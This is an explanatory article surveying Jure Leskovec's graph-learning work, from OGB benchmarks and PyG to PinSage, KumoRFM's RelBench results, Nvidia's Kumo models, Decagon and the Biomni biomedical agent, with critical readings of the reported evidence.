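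The paper on the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) describes 15 datasets, the largest of which is a citation network of 111 million papers. Each dataset has a fixed split and scoring rule. One contains 2.4 million Amazon products, with links between those that customers buy together, and the task is to assign each product to one of 47 categories. Methods are trained on the best-selling 8 per cent of products, tuned on the next 2 per cent and tested on the remaining 90 per cent. This imitates a shop that labels its most popular products by hand and uses a program to label the rest. Other datasets split papers by date or proteins by species.

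The table gives scores out of 100 from the paper's own experiments. The scoring rule differs from row to row, so scores are comparable only within a row. Where nodes had their own features, the experiments used them alongside node2vec's embeddings.

| Task | Realistic split by | No graph method | node2vec | GraphSAGE | GraphSAGE, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories | Sales rank | 61.1 | 72.5 | 78.5 | 88.2 |
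| Protein functions | Species | 72.0 | 68.8 | 77.7 | 87.8 |
| Subjects of papers | Date | 55.5 | 70.1 | 71.5 | – |
| Drug interactions | Protein target | – | 23.3 | 53.9 | 80.9 |
| Collaborations between authors | Date | 19.3 | 48.9 | 48.1 | – |
| Links between proteins | Type of experiment | 0.5 | 22.3 | 16.6 | – |

Random splits inflated GraphSAGE's scores by about 10 points on products and protein functions, and by 27 points on drug interactions. The effect was smaller for predicting the subjects of papers, where a GCN scored less than 2 points lower on the realistic split.

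GraphSAGE, the newer method, is ahead of node2vec on four of the six tasks, but node2vec is well ahead at predicting links between proteins. Matrix factorisation, an older technique that, like node2vec, learns a separate list of numbers for each node, beats both on that task, with a score of 32.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that a node's position in the network matters more for such links, and that graph neural networks can't capture it on their own.

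OGB publishes results on leaderboards. The test data are public, so a team could try many versions of a method and submit whichever happens to score best. According to Open Graph Benchmark's *Updates from OGB*, since July 2020 teams have also had to report their validation scores and the settings they tuned, which makes such selection easier to detect. The organisers have also withdrawn faulty datasets, including one where the task was to predict the name of a piece of code and the name sometimes appeared in the code. Maintenance has since slowed, and as of June 2026 the latest entry in the change log was three years old.

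### Are the benchmarks good enough?

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) made the most direct criticism, arguing in *Position* that graph learning will lose relevance unless its benchmarks improve. Their co-authors included Perozzi, who co-developed DeepWalk, and Michael Bronstein, who was on OGB's steering committee. They credited OGB with making tests more standardised, but argued that many of its datasets are far from important real uses. For example, OGB represents molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds, without the three-dimensional shape that affects how a molecule behaves. They added that researchers had paid less attention to OGB's larger and more practical datasets.

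They also doubt that the graphs always help. In one experiment, they replaced the real bonds in three of OGB's molecule datasets with a fixed pattern of links unrelated to the molecule. The graph neural networks did as well or better with the meaningless links in five of nine comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the meaningless links had the higher average in only three of the nine, and each average came from three runs. On one dataset, the real bonds were better for all three networks, by 2.5 to 8.4 points.

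OGB's own results show that the problem isn't universal. Ignoring the graph lowers accuracy by 17 points when predicting product categories and by 16 when predicting the subjects of papers. But those gaps depend on the simple text features used in 2020, and better features might shrink them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues want every benchmark to report a baseline that ignores the graph, which OGB already did for its node prediction tasks.

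Their evidence on tuning is stronger. On a large OGB molecule dataset, papers on graph transformers, a newer type of model, routinely compared their results with a graph neural network's 2021 error of 0.1195. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues enlarged and retuned that network, which reduced its error to 0.0913, or 0.0898 with extra structural features. The best transformer in their comparison had an error of 0.0832, so its advantage shrinks from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent. The retuned network has six times as many parameters as the original, but this makes it closer in size to the transformers.

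GraphSAGE's scores show the same problem. On a dataset of Amazon ratings, it scored 53.6 in an earlier study that had added extra layers and made other changes, but 43.4 when Bechler-Speicher and colleagues removed them. Even when a leaderboard uses the same data and scoring rule for every method, some methods may have received much more work than others.

Leskovec and his co-authors on the PyG library cited the criticism later in 2025, but for a different purpose. *PyG 2.0* (Fey, Sunil and colleagues, 2025) cites it to support the view that combinatorial optimisation, such as planning delivery routes, is a promising use of graph neural networks. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues agree that the field is promising, and recommend it, along with relational databases, as a source of better benchmarks. For relational databases, they point to RelBench, a project from Leskovec's circle.

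### PyG

PyG is a free library for building graph neural networks on top of PyTorch, a general machine learning library. It treats almost all of these networks as variations on one pattern, message passing. Each of a node's neighbours sends it a message, and the program combines the messages and uses the result to update the node's list of numbers. In GraphSAGE's mean version, the message is the neighbour's current list and the combination is the mean. A researcher writes these parts separately, which makes it easy to change one and keep the rest, and PyG runs them efficiently on graphics processors.

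Matthias Fey and Jan Eric Lenssen published the library in 2019 as PyTorch Geometric (PyG). Leskovec wasn't an author of that paper, so the conference biography that says he "created" PyG is wrong. Stanford's statement that he "co-authored" it is fair for the later versions. By 2020 Fey, then at TU Dortmund University, was working with Leskovec's group on OGB. With version 2.0, the code moved from a personal account to one for the whole team. According to PyG's *Community News and Events*, this was to reflect the collaboration between Dortmund and Stanford. The same version added GraphGym, a tool for comparing many designs of graph neural network. Rex Ying, who had co-written the GraphSAGE paper at Stanford, and Jiaxuan You presented it as members of PyG's core team.

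Kumo later became central to the project. Eleven of the 2025 paper's thirteen authors, including Fey, Lenssen and Leskovec, list Kumo as an affiliation. The other two were at Nvidia, which bought Kumo a year later. The paper describes what the team had added since version 2.0 but doesn't divide the credit among Stanford, Kumo and outside contributors.

Many of the additions suit company data. PyG can now handle graphs with several types of nodes and edges, such as customers, products and purchases. It can also restrict a graph to what existed at a given date, so a model predicting March sales doesn't learn from April's. Users can keep very large graphs in external storage and load only the parts they need. Fey and colleagues report that compiling the code and skipping unnecessary calculations cut GraphSAGE's running time in their test from 9.45 to 1.96 milliseconds.

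The library also connects graphs to large language models. One method finds the part of a graph relevant to a question, encodes it with a graph neural network and passes the result to the language model. In a test that Fey and colleagues cite, the method raised accuracy from 16 to 32 per cent. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the gain may differ with current ones.

PyG is still in active development. Version 2.8, released in 2026, supports recent versions of PyTorch and adds the GraphLand benchmark and a tool for turning RelBench databases into graphs. Its release notes list 82 code changes from 16 contributors, down from 282 changes and 53 contributors for version 2.7 in 2025. Releases don't cover equal periods, so the drop isn't a clear sign of decline. The team has removed its examples for training across several machines and now directs users to Nvidia's software instead.

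## Graph learning in use at Pinterest, Kumo and in biomedicine

A benchmark score measures how well a method predicts answers already in a dataset, but a company also needs to know whether the method can handle the company's own data and whether users respond better to the results. For Leskovec's methods, the strongest evidence on both questions comes from Pinterest, where he was chief scientist.

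### PinSage

Pinterest users save images, called pins, to collections called boards. In 2018 the site had 2 billion pins and 1 billion boards, with 18 billion edges between them. In *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2018), Ying, He and colleagues adapted GraphSAGE to this graph and called the result PinSage. Leskovec was one of the six authors, five of whom worked at Pinterest.

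GraphSAGE takes a random sample of each node's neighbours. PinSage instead starts many short random walks from a pin, counts how often they reach each other node, and keeps the most visited nodes as the pin's neighbours, even if they have no direct link to it. Each neighbour's weight is its share of the neighbours' total visits, so three neighbours visited 50, 30 and 20 times get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. PinSage then takes a weighted mean of the neighbours' numbers and combines it with the pin's own, much as GraphSAGE does. It keeps the same number of neighbours however many pins a board holds, which limits the computation. With 10 neighbours, training took 20 hours and PinSage found 60 per cent of the related pins in an offline test. With 50, training took 78 hours and it found 67 per cent.

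PinSage learned from 1.2 billion pairs of pins in which a user had interacted with one straight after the other. For a pair q and i and an unrelated pin n, the training error is:

max(0, z_q·z_n − z_q·z_i + Δ)

Here z is a pin's embedding and Δ is a required margin. With Δ at 0.1 and the related pair scoring 0.7, the error is zero if the unrelated pair scores 0.5. If the unrelated pair scores 0.65, the error is 0.05, and the program adjusts its weights. Most random pins are too easy to tell apart from a related one, as when q is a recipe and the random pin is a photograph of a car. The researchers therefore added harder examples after the first pass through the data, using pins that ranked between 2,000th and 5,000th in relatedness to q.

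The graph was too large for GPU memory, so the team kept it in main memory. CPUs prepared the small part needed for the next step while the GPUs worked on the current one. The team trained PinSage on a fifth of the boards and then applied it to the whole graph, as GraphSAGE's design allows. Computing embeddings for all 3 billion nodes took less than a day.

In the offline test, the researchers took pairs of related pins that they had kept out of training and checked whether the second pin was among the 500 closest to the first in a sample of 5 million. PinSage succeeded for 67 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent for the best system that used only images and text. Replacing PinSage's weighted mean with a plain one lowered its success rate to 46 per cent.

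This comparison probably favors PinSage. The pairs came from users who had been browsing recommendations from Pixie, Pinterest's existing system, which also relies on random walks. The related pins in the test were therefore ones that random walks could find. For this reason, Ying and colleagues left Pixie out of the offline test, but they included it when they asked people to judge which of two recommendations was more closely related to a pin.

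| PinSage against | PinSage better | Other system better | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 28.4% | 21.9% | 49.7% |
| Text only | 36.9% | 14.0% | 49.1% |
| Images and text | 22.6% | 15.1% | 57.5% |
| Pixie | 32.5% | 19.6% | 46.4% |

The paper's summary reports that people preferred PinSage about 60 per cent of the time, but this figure excludes draws, which were around half of all comparisons. PinSage still won more often than it lost against every system. The result against Pixie is the most useful because Pixie also used the graph.

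The A/B tests measured how often users saved a pin that Pinterest had recommended on their home page. PinSage raised this rate by 10 to 30 per cent over recommendations based on images or text alone. If users had been saving 100 of every 10,000 recommended pins, they would now save 110 to 130. In the paper's introduction, Ying and colleagues claim gains of 30 to 100 per cent in "user engagement", but the lower range is more reliable because the results section specifies what was measured and compared. They give no margin of error, number of users or length of test. They also don't report an A/B test against Pixie, so the live results show the value of adding the graph, but not whether PinSage's neural network used it better than Pixie's simple random walks.

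Stanford Bio-X says Facebook, Uber, YouTube and Amazon have also adopted work from Leskovec's group, but it doesn't name the products or report any results.

### From a database to a prediction

Kumo brought graph learning to ordinary company records. Most companies keep these in a relational database, a set of tables whose rows refer to one another. For example, an order contains a customer number that matches a row in the customer table. *Relational Deep Learning* (2023), by Fey, Leskovec and others, proposed treating each row as a node and each reference as an edge, so that a graph neural network can learn from the linked tables directly. Without this method, an analyst has to combine the tables into one first, with columns such as "orders in the last month", and repeat much of the work for each new question.

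The 2023 method still needed a new training run for every question. In May 2025, Fey, Kocijan and colleagues presented *KumoRFM*, a model they had trained only once, on public databases and artificial data. It answers new questions using examples supplied along with them. Large language models can do something similar when a user shows them a few solved cases.

Suppose a shop wants to know on 7 April which customers will churn, meaning that they will place no order in the next 30 days. The user writes this definition as a short query. KumoRFM then goes back to earlier dates, such as 8 March, and takes the database as it stood that day. Customers who ordered nothing over the following 30 days become examples of churn, and the others become examples of customers who stayed. No date after 8 March works for this, because the 30 days wouldn't be over by 7 April. The prediction for a current customer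 is:

ŷ = F(G, {(G₁, y₁), …, (Gₙ, yₙ)})

G is the part of the graph around that customer, including their orders and the products in them. G₁ to Gₙ are the corresponding parts for past customers, and y₁ to yₙ record whether each one left. F's weights stay fixed. The model compares the current customer's graph with the past ones and predicts churn if the current graph looks more like those of customers who left.

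The second version of the model, described in *KumoRFM-2* (Hudovernik, López and colleagues, 2026), instead takes in the past outcomes at the start, while it is still processing individual tables, so it can ignore columns irrelevant to churn. It can also query large databases where they are, whereas the first version had to load the data into memory.

Hudovernik and colleagues also show why combining tables in advance can lose information. For example, customers might leave only after an order that is both late and damaged. Suppose one customer has had a late order and a separate damaged one, while another has had one order with both problems and one with neither. A table that only counts late and damaged orders would show one of each for both customers, although only the second will leave. In a test built on this principle, models that used such counts did no better than chance, while KumoRFM-2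 made no errors. The researchers designed the test to expose this weakness, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in real databases.

### Results on RelBench

The main test of these models is RelBench, a collection of public databases with fixed prediction tasks. Its first release, in 2023, had two databases. *RelBench* (2024), by Robinson, Ranjan and ten colleagues, including Leskovec, Fey and Lenssen, describes the full version. Those last three also co-wrote both KumoRFM papers, and Leskovec helped develop RelGNN, the strongest competitor to KumoRFM-2.

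The table shows results from Hudovernik and colleagues for yes-or-no questions. The score is the percent chance that a model ranks a random customer who leaves above a random one who stays, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The data scientist was one person with five years of experience, who prepared the data by hand for an ordinary prediction program.

| Method | Trained for each task? | Average of 12 tasks | Churn, Amazon customers | Churn, H&M customers |
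|---|---|---|---|---|
| One table only | Yes | 63.7 | 52.2 | 55.2 |
| Data scientist | Yes | 75.6 | 67.6 | 69.0 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 75.8 | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| RelGNN | Yes | 78.1 | 71.0 | 70.9 |
| KumoRFM | No | 76.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| KumoRFM-2 | No | 79.6 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

KumoRFM-2 has the best average, which is impressive for a model that had no training on these tasks. But most of its 1.5-point lead over RelGNN comes from two tasks about Formula 1 drivers. On the other ten tasks, the lead is only about 0.3 points. On customer churn, the example Kumo used most often, both versions of KumoRFM did worse than GraphSAGE, a method from 2017.

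The amount of data explains much of this. KumoRFM-2 looked at no more than 10,000 past examples, while the Amazon tasks offer up to 5.1 million for training. A large shop that cares about one question may therefore still do better with a model trained for it. KumoRFM-2 is more attractive for a company with few past cases, or with many questions and no time to build a model for each. There is also a middle course, since the model can be trained further on a single task. On SALT, a benchmark of business records from the software company SAP, this raised its score from 0.83 to 0.89 and took less than two minutes per task. The best rival scored 0.79. (A score of 1 means that the correct answer always came first in the model's ranking, and 0.5 is what it would get if the answer always came second.)

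Some of the same people made RelBench and KumoRFM, but that doesn't make the scores wrong. The tasks and test scripts are public, and Hudovernik and colleagues kept the benchmark databases out of the model's original training. Still, people who have worked with a benchmark for years know what kinds of model score well on it, and can design one accordingly without training on its data. Results on other teams' benchmarks are therefore a useful check. On one of these, 4DBInfer, KumoRFM-2 didn't come first on any of the five tasks, and it averaged 79.96 against 79.94 for the best trained graph model.

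Outsiders have matched Kumo's results but haven't done much to verify them. On a RelBench leaderboard in June 2026, Leeroo's Kapso system led with an average of 81.2, followed by a version of KumoRFM trained further for each task, at 81.1. *OpenRFM* (2026) lists KumoRFM-2 as closed, meaning other researchers could query it but not examine or retrain it. A software project also called OpenRFM has reimplemented the model's main ideas from scratch. Researchers can use this version to test whether the ideas work, but not whether Kumo's own model is as accurate as reported.

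Evidence from paying customers would be even more valuable. Kumo had several large ones, but the KumoRFM-2 paper includes no live test like Pinterest's. A shop also needs more than a prediction of which customers will leave, because it has to persuade them to stay.

### Leskovec's case for specialised models

Leskovec has promoted these models mainly for their speed. According to Goldman, he told Fortune in May 2025 that users only had to point the model at their data and define churn to get a prediction a second later. This describes the calculation fairly but leaves out the setup. Hudovernik and colleagues advise users to start with a few relevant tables, add more gradually, and check that the model can reach the information it needs. This work still requires someone who knows the database.

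In his September 2025 slides, *Foundation Models for Structured Business Data*, Leskovec (2025) claimed a 10 per cent gain in accuracy from relational context and 95 per cent less work preparing data. Whether the accuracy figure holds depends on the comparison. The version of KumoRFM at the time beat a model that saw only one table by 13 points, but the data scientist by only about 1 point. When predicting amounts, such as future sales, its average error was slightly larger than the data scientist's. The saving in labour is easier to believe, since preparing the data by hand took hours or days for each task.

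Other researchers doubt that company databases need a specialised model of this kind. One alternative, RDBLearn, automatically combines a database's tables and passes the result to a model made for single tables. It scored 76.0 on the twelve RelBench tasks, well below KumoRFM-2, but came within 1.4 points of it on 4DBInfer. A team that already has a good single-table model might reasonably accept the lower scores.

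General language models did worse, averaging about 69 on RelBench. Hudovernik and colleagues conclude that such models are poorly suited to this kind of data. Their evidence is already old, since one of the two methods dates from 2024, and both methods required the model to read database records as text. A current AI agent could instead write its own database queries and train a prediction model on the results. RelAgent, which *OpenRFM* describes, already writes queries, but it needs a long search and a new model for each task. Agents may become Kumo's main competitors, or its main customers, since Kumo also designed its model for agents to use.

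### Kumo Relational

Nvidia kept the Kumo name after buying the company. In October 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) announced a family of Kumo models, with freely available weights, for business data. The family includes Kumo Relational, for linked tables, and Kumo Tabular, for single tables. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular Sets a New Accuracy-Efficiency Frontier for Tabular Prediction* (Qu, 2026) had introduced Kumo Tabular in September.

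Kumo Relational is a different model from KumoRFM-2. According to NVIDIA's *Kumo Relational Foundation Model (NIM)*, version 1.1 starts from the weights of TabICLv2, a single-table model that KumoRFM-2 had beaten on SALT by 0.83 to 0.71. This suggests that single-table and relational approaches are converging. It also makes KumoRFM-2's RelBench scores weak evidence of the new model's accuracy, and NVIDIA's page gives no scores for it.

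Companies may use version 1.1 commercially, which the licence for version 1.0 doesn't allow. The newer version predicts only categories and amounts, while version 1.0 also handles forecasts and future links, such as which product a customer will buy next. Users of version 1.1 must also supply the labelled past examples themselves. To predict churn, for example, a shop would first have to work out which of its past customers left, a step that KumoRFM did automatically.

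### Side effects of drug combinations

Leskovec's biomedical work also began with graphs. *Modeling polypharmacy side effects with graph convolutional networks* (Zitnik, Agrawal and Leskovec, 2018), from his time at the Biohub, was an attempt to predict the side effects of taking two drugs together. Trials can't cover every pair, because even 1,000 drugs form almost 500,000 pairs.

Their model, Decagon, uses a graph of drugs and proteins. Edges show which proteins a drug acts on, which proteins interact, and which pairs of drugs have known side effects in combination. There are 964 types of edge between drugs, one for each side effect. A graph neural network computes an embedding for every drug and protein, and a second part of the model uses the embeddings of two drugs to estimate the probability of each side effect. Two drugs that act on different proteins may still be risky together if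 those proteins interact, and the graph includes those interactions.

The researchers tested Decagon on recorded side effects, not on cells or patients. An edge in these records links a side effect to a drug combination, but the combination may not have caused it, because people who take two drugs together are often sicker than those who take one. Filling gaps among well-studied drugs is also much easier than predicting what an unfamiliar drug will do. GraphSAGE, for example, did far worse on the Open Graph Benchmark's drug interaction task when the test drugs acted on different proteins from the training drugs. Decagon's predictions are best used to decide which combinations to investigate first.

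### Biomni

Biomni, Leskovec's best-known recent project in biomedicine, is an AI agent, not a graph neural network. The agent is a language model that plans a task, writes and runs code, and uses the results to choose its next step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues first described it in *Biomni*, a May 2025 preprint with Leskovec as last author, and *Science* published the work in July 2026. The team searched biology preprints for the software and databases that researchers use most, then gave the agent 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Leskovec compares an agent without tools to a carpenter who can only talk (Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026)).

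The team tested Biomni on standard sets of questions and, for some tasks, against human experts. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Biomni*, the system matched the experts on two parts of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, which involved looking up facts in databases and answering questions about DNA and protein sequences. Both tasks are routine in research and have checkable answers. It is harder to score how well a system chooses a worthwhile question or interprets an ambiguous result.

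One user gave Biomni more than 450 files of data on blood glucose, food and physical activity, and asked it for interesting hypotheses. In 40 minutes it cleaned and combined the files, drew charts and found a link between food intake and body temperature. Leskovec estimates that a person would have needed at least 60 hours, which would make Biomni at least 90 times as fast, but nobody timed a person on the same task. The finding is less remarkable, since physiologists have long known that eating raises body temperature slightly. Stanford's account doesn't mention a follow-up laboratory experiment.

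Laboratory work remains Biomni's main limitation. An article from epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that Biomni has only early links to laboratory robots, is still untested in important areas of biomedicine, and can produce plausible but wrong results. Scripps AI Enablement warns that the code Biomni writes runs with full system privileges by default, so a laboratory with patient data should isolate Biomni from the rest of its network.

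More than 10,000 laboratories have used the prototype, according to Stanford University, which is strong evidence of demand but doesn't show how often they use it or how much it helps. Biomni is open source, and Kexin Huang, who led the project as Leskovec's doctoral student, now runs a start-up to sell the technology.

Leskovec said in July 2026 that the obstacle in biomedical science was the slow work of reading papers, cleaning data and writing code, "not intelligence or ideas". The glucose example supports him on data analysis. But if results can be plausible and wrong, researchers spend some of the time saved checking them. Many biological questions also require experiments that take weeks, which faster analysis doesn't shorten. It could even lengthen the queue for the laboratory by producing more hypotheses to test.

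He and Huang also say that Biomni will leave ideas and judgement to scientists, and Huang expects that choosing a line of research will always require a human. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. Biomni's tests show what one agent could do with the language models of its time. Biomni also already proposes hypotheses and further experiments, which are part of the work Huang wants to reserve for people.
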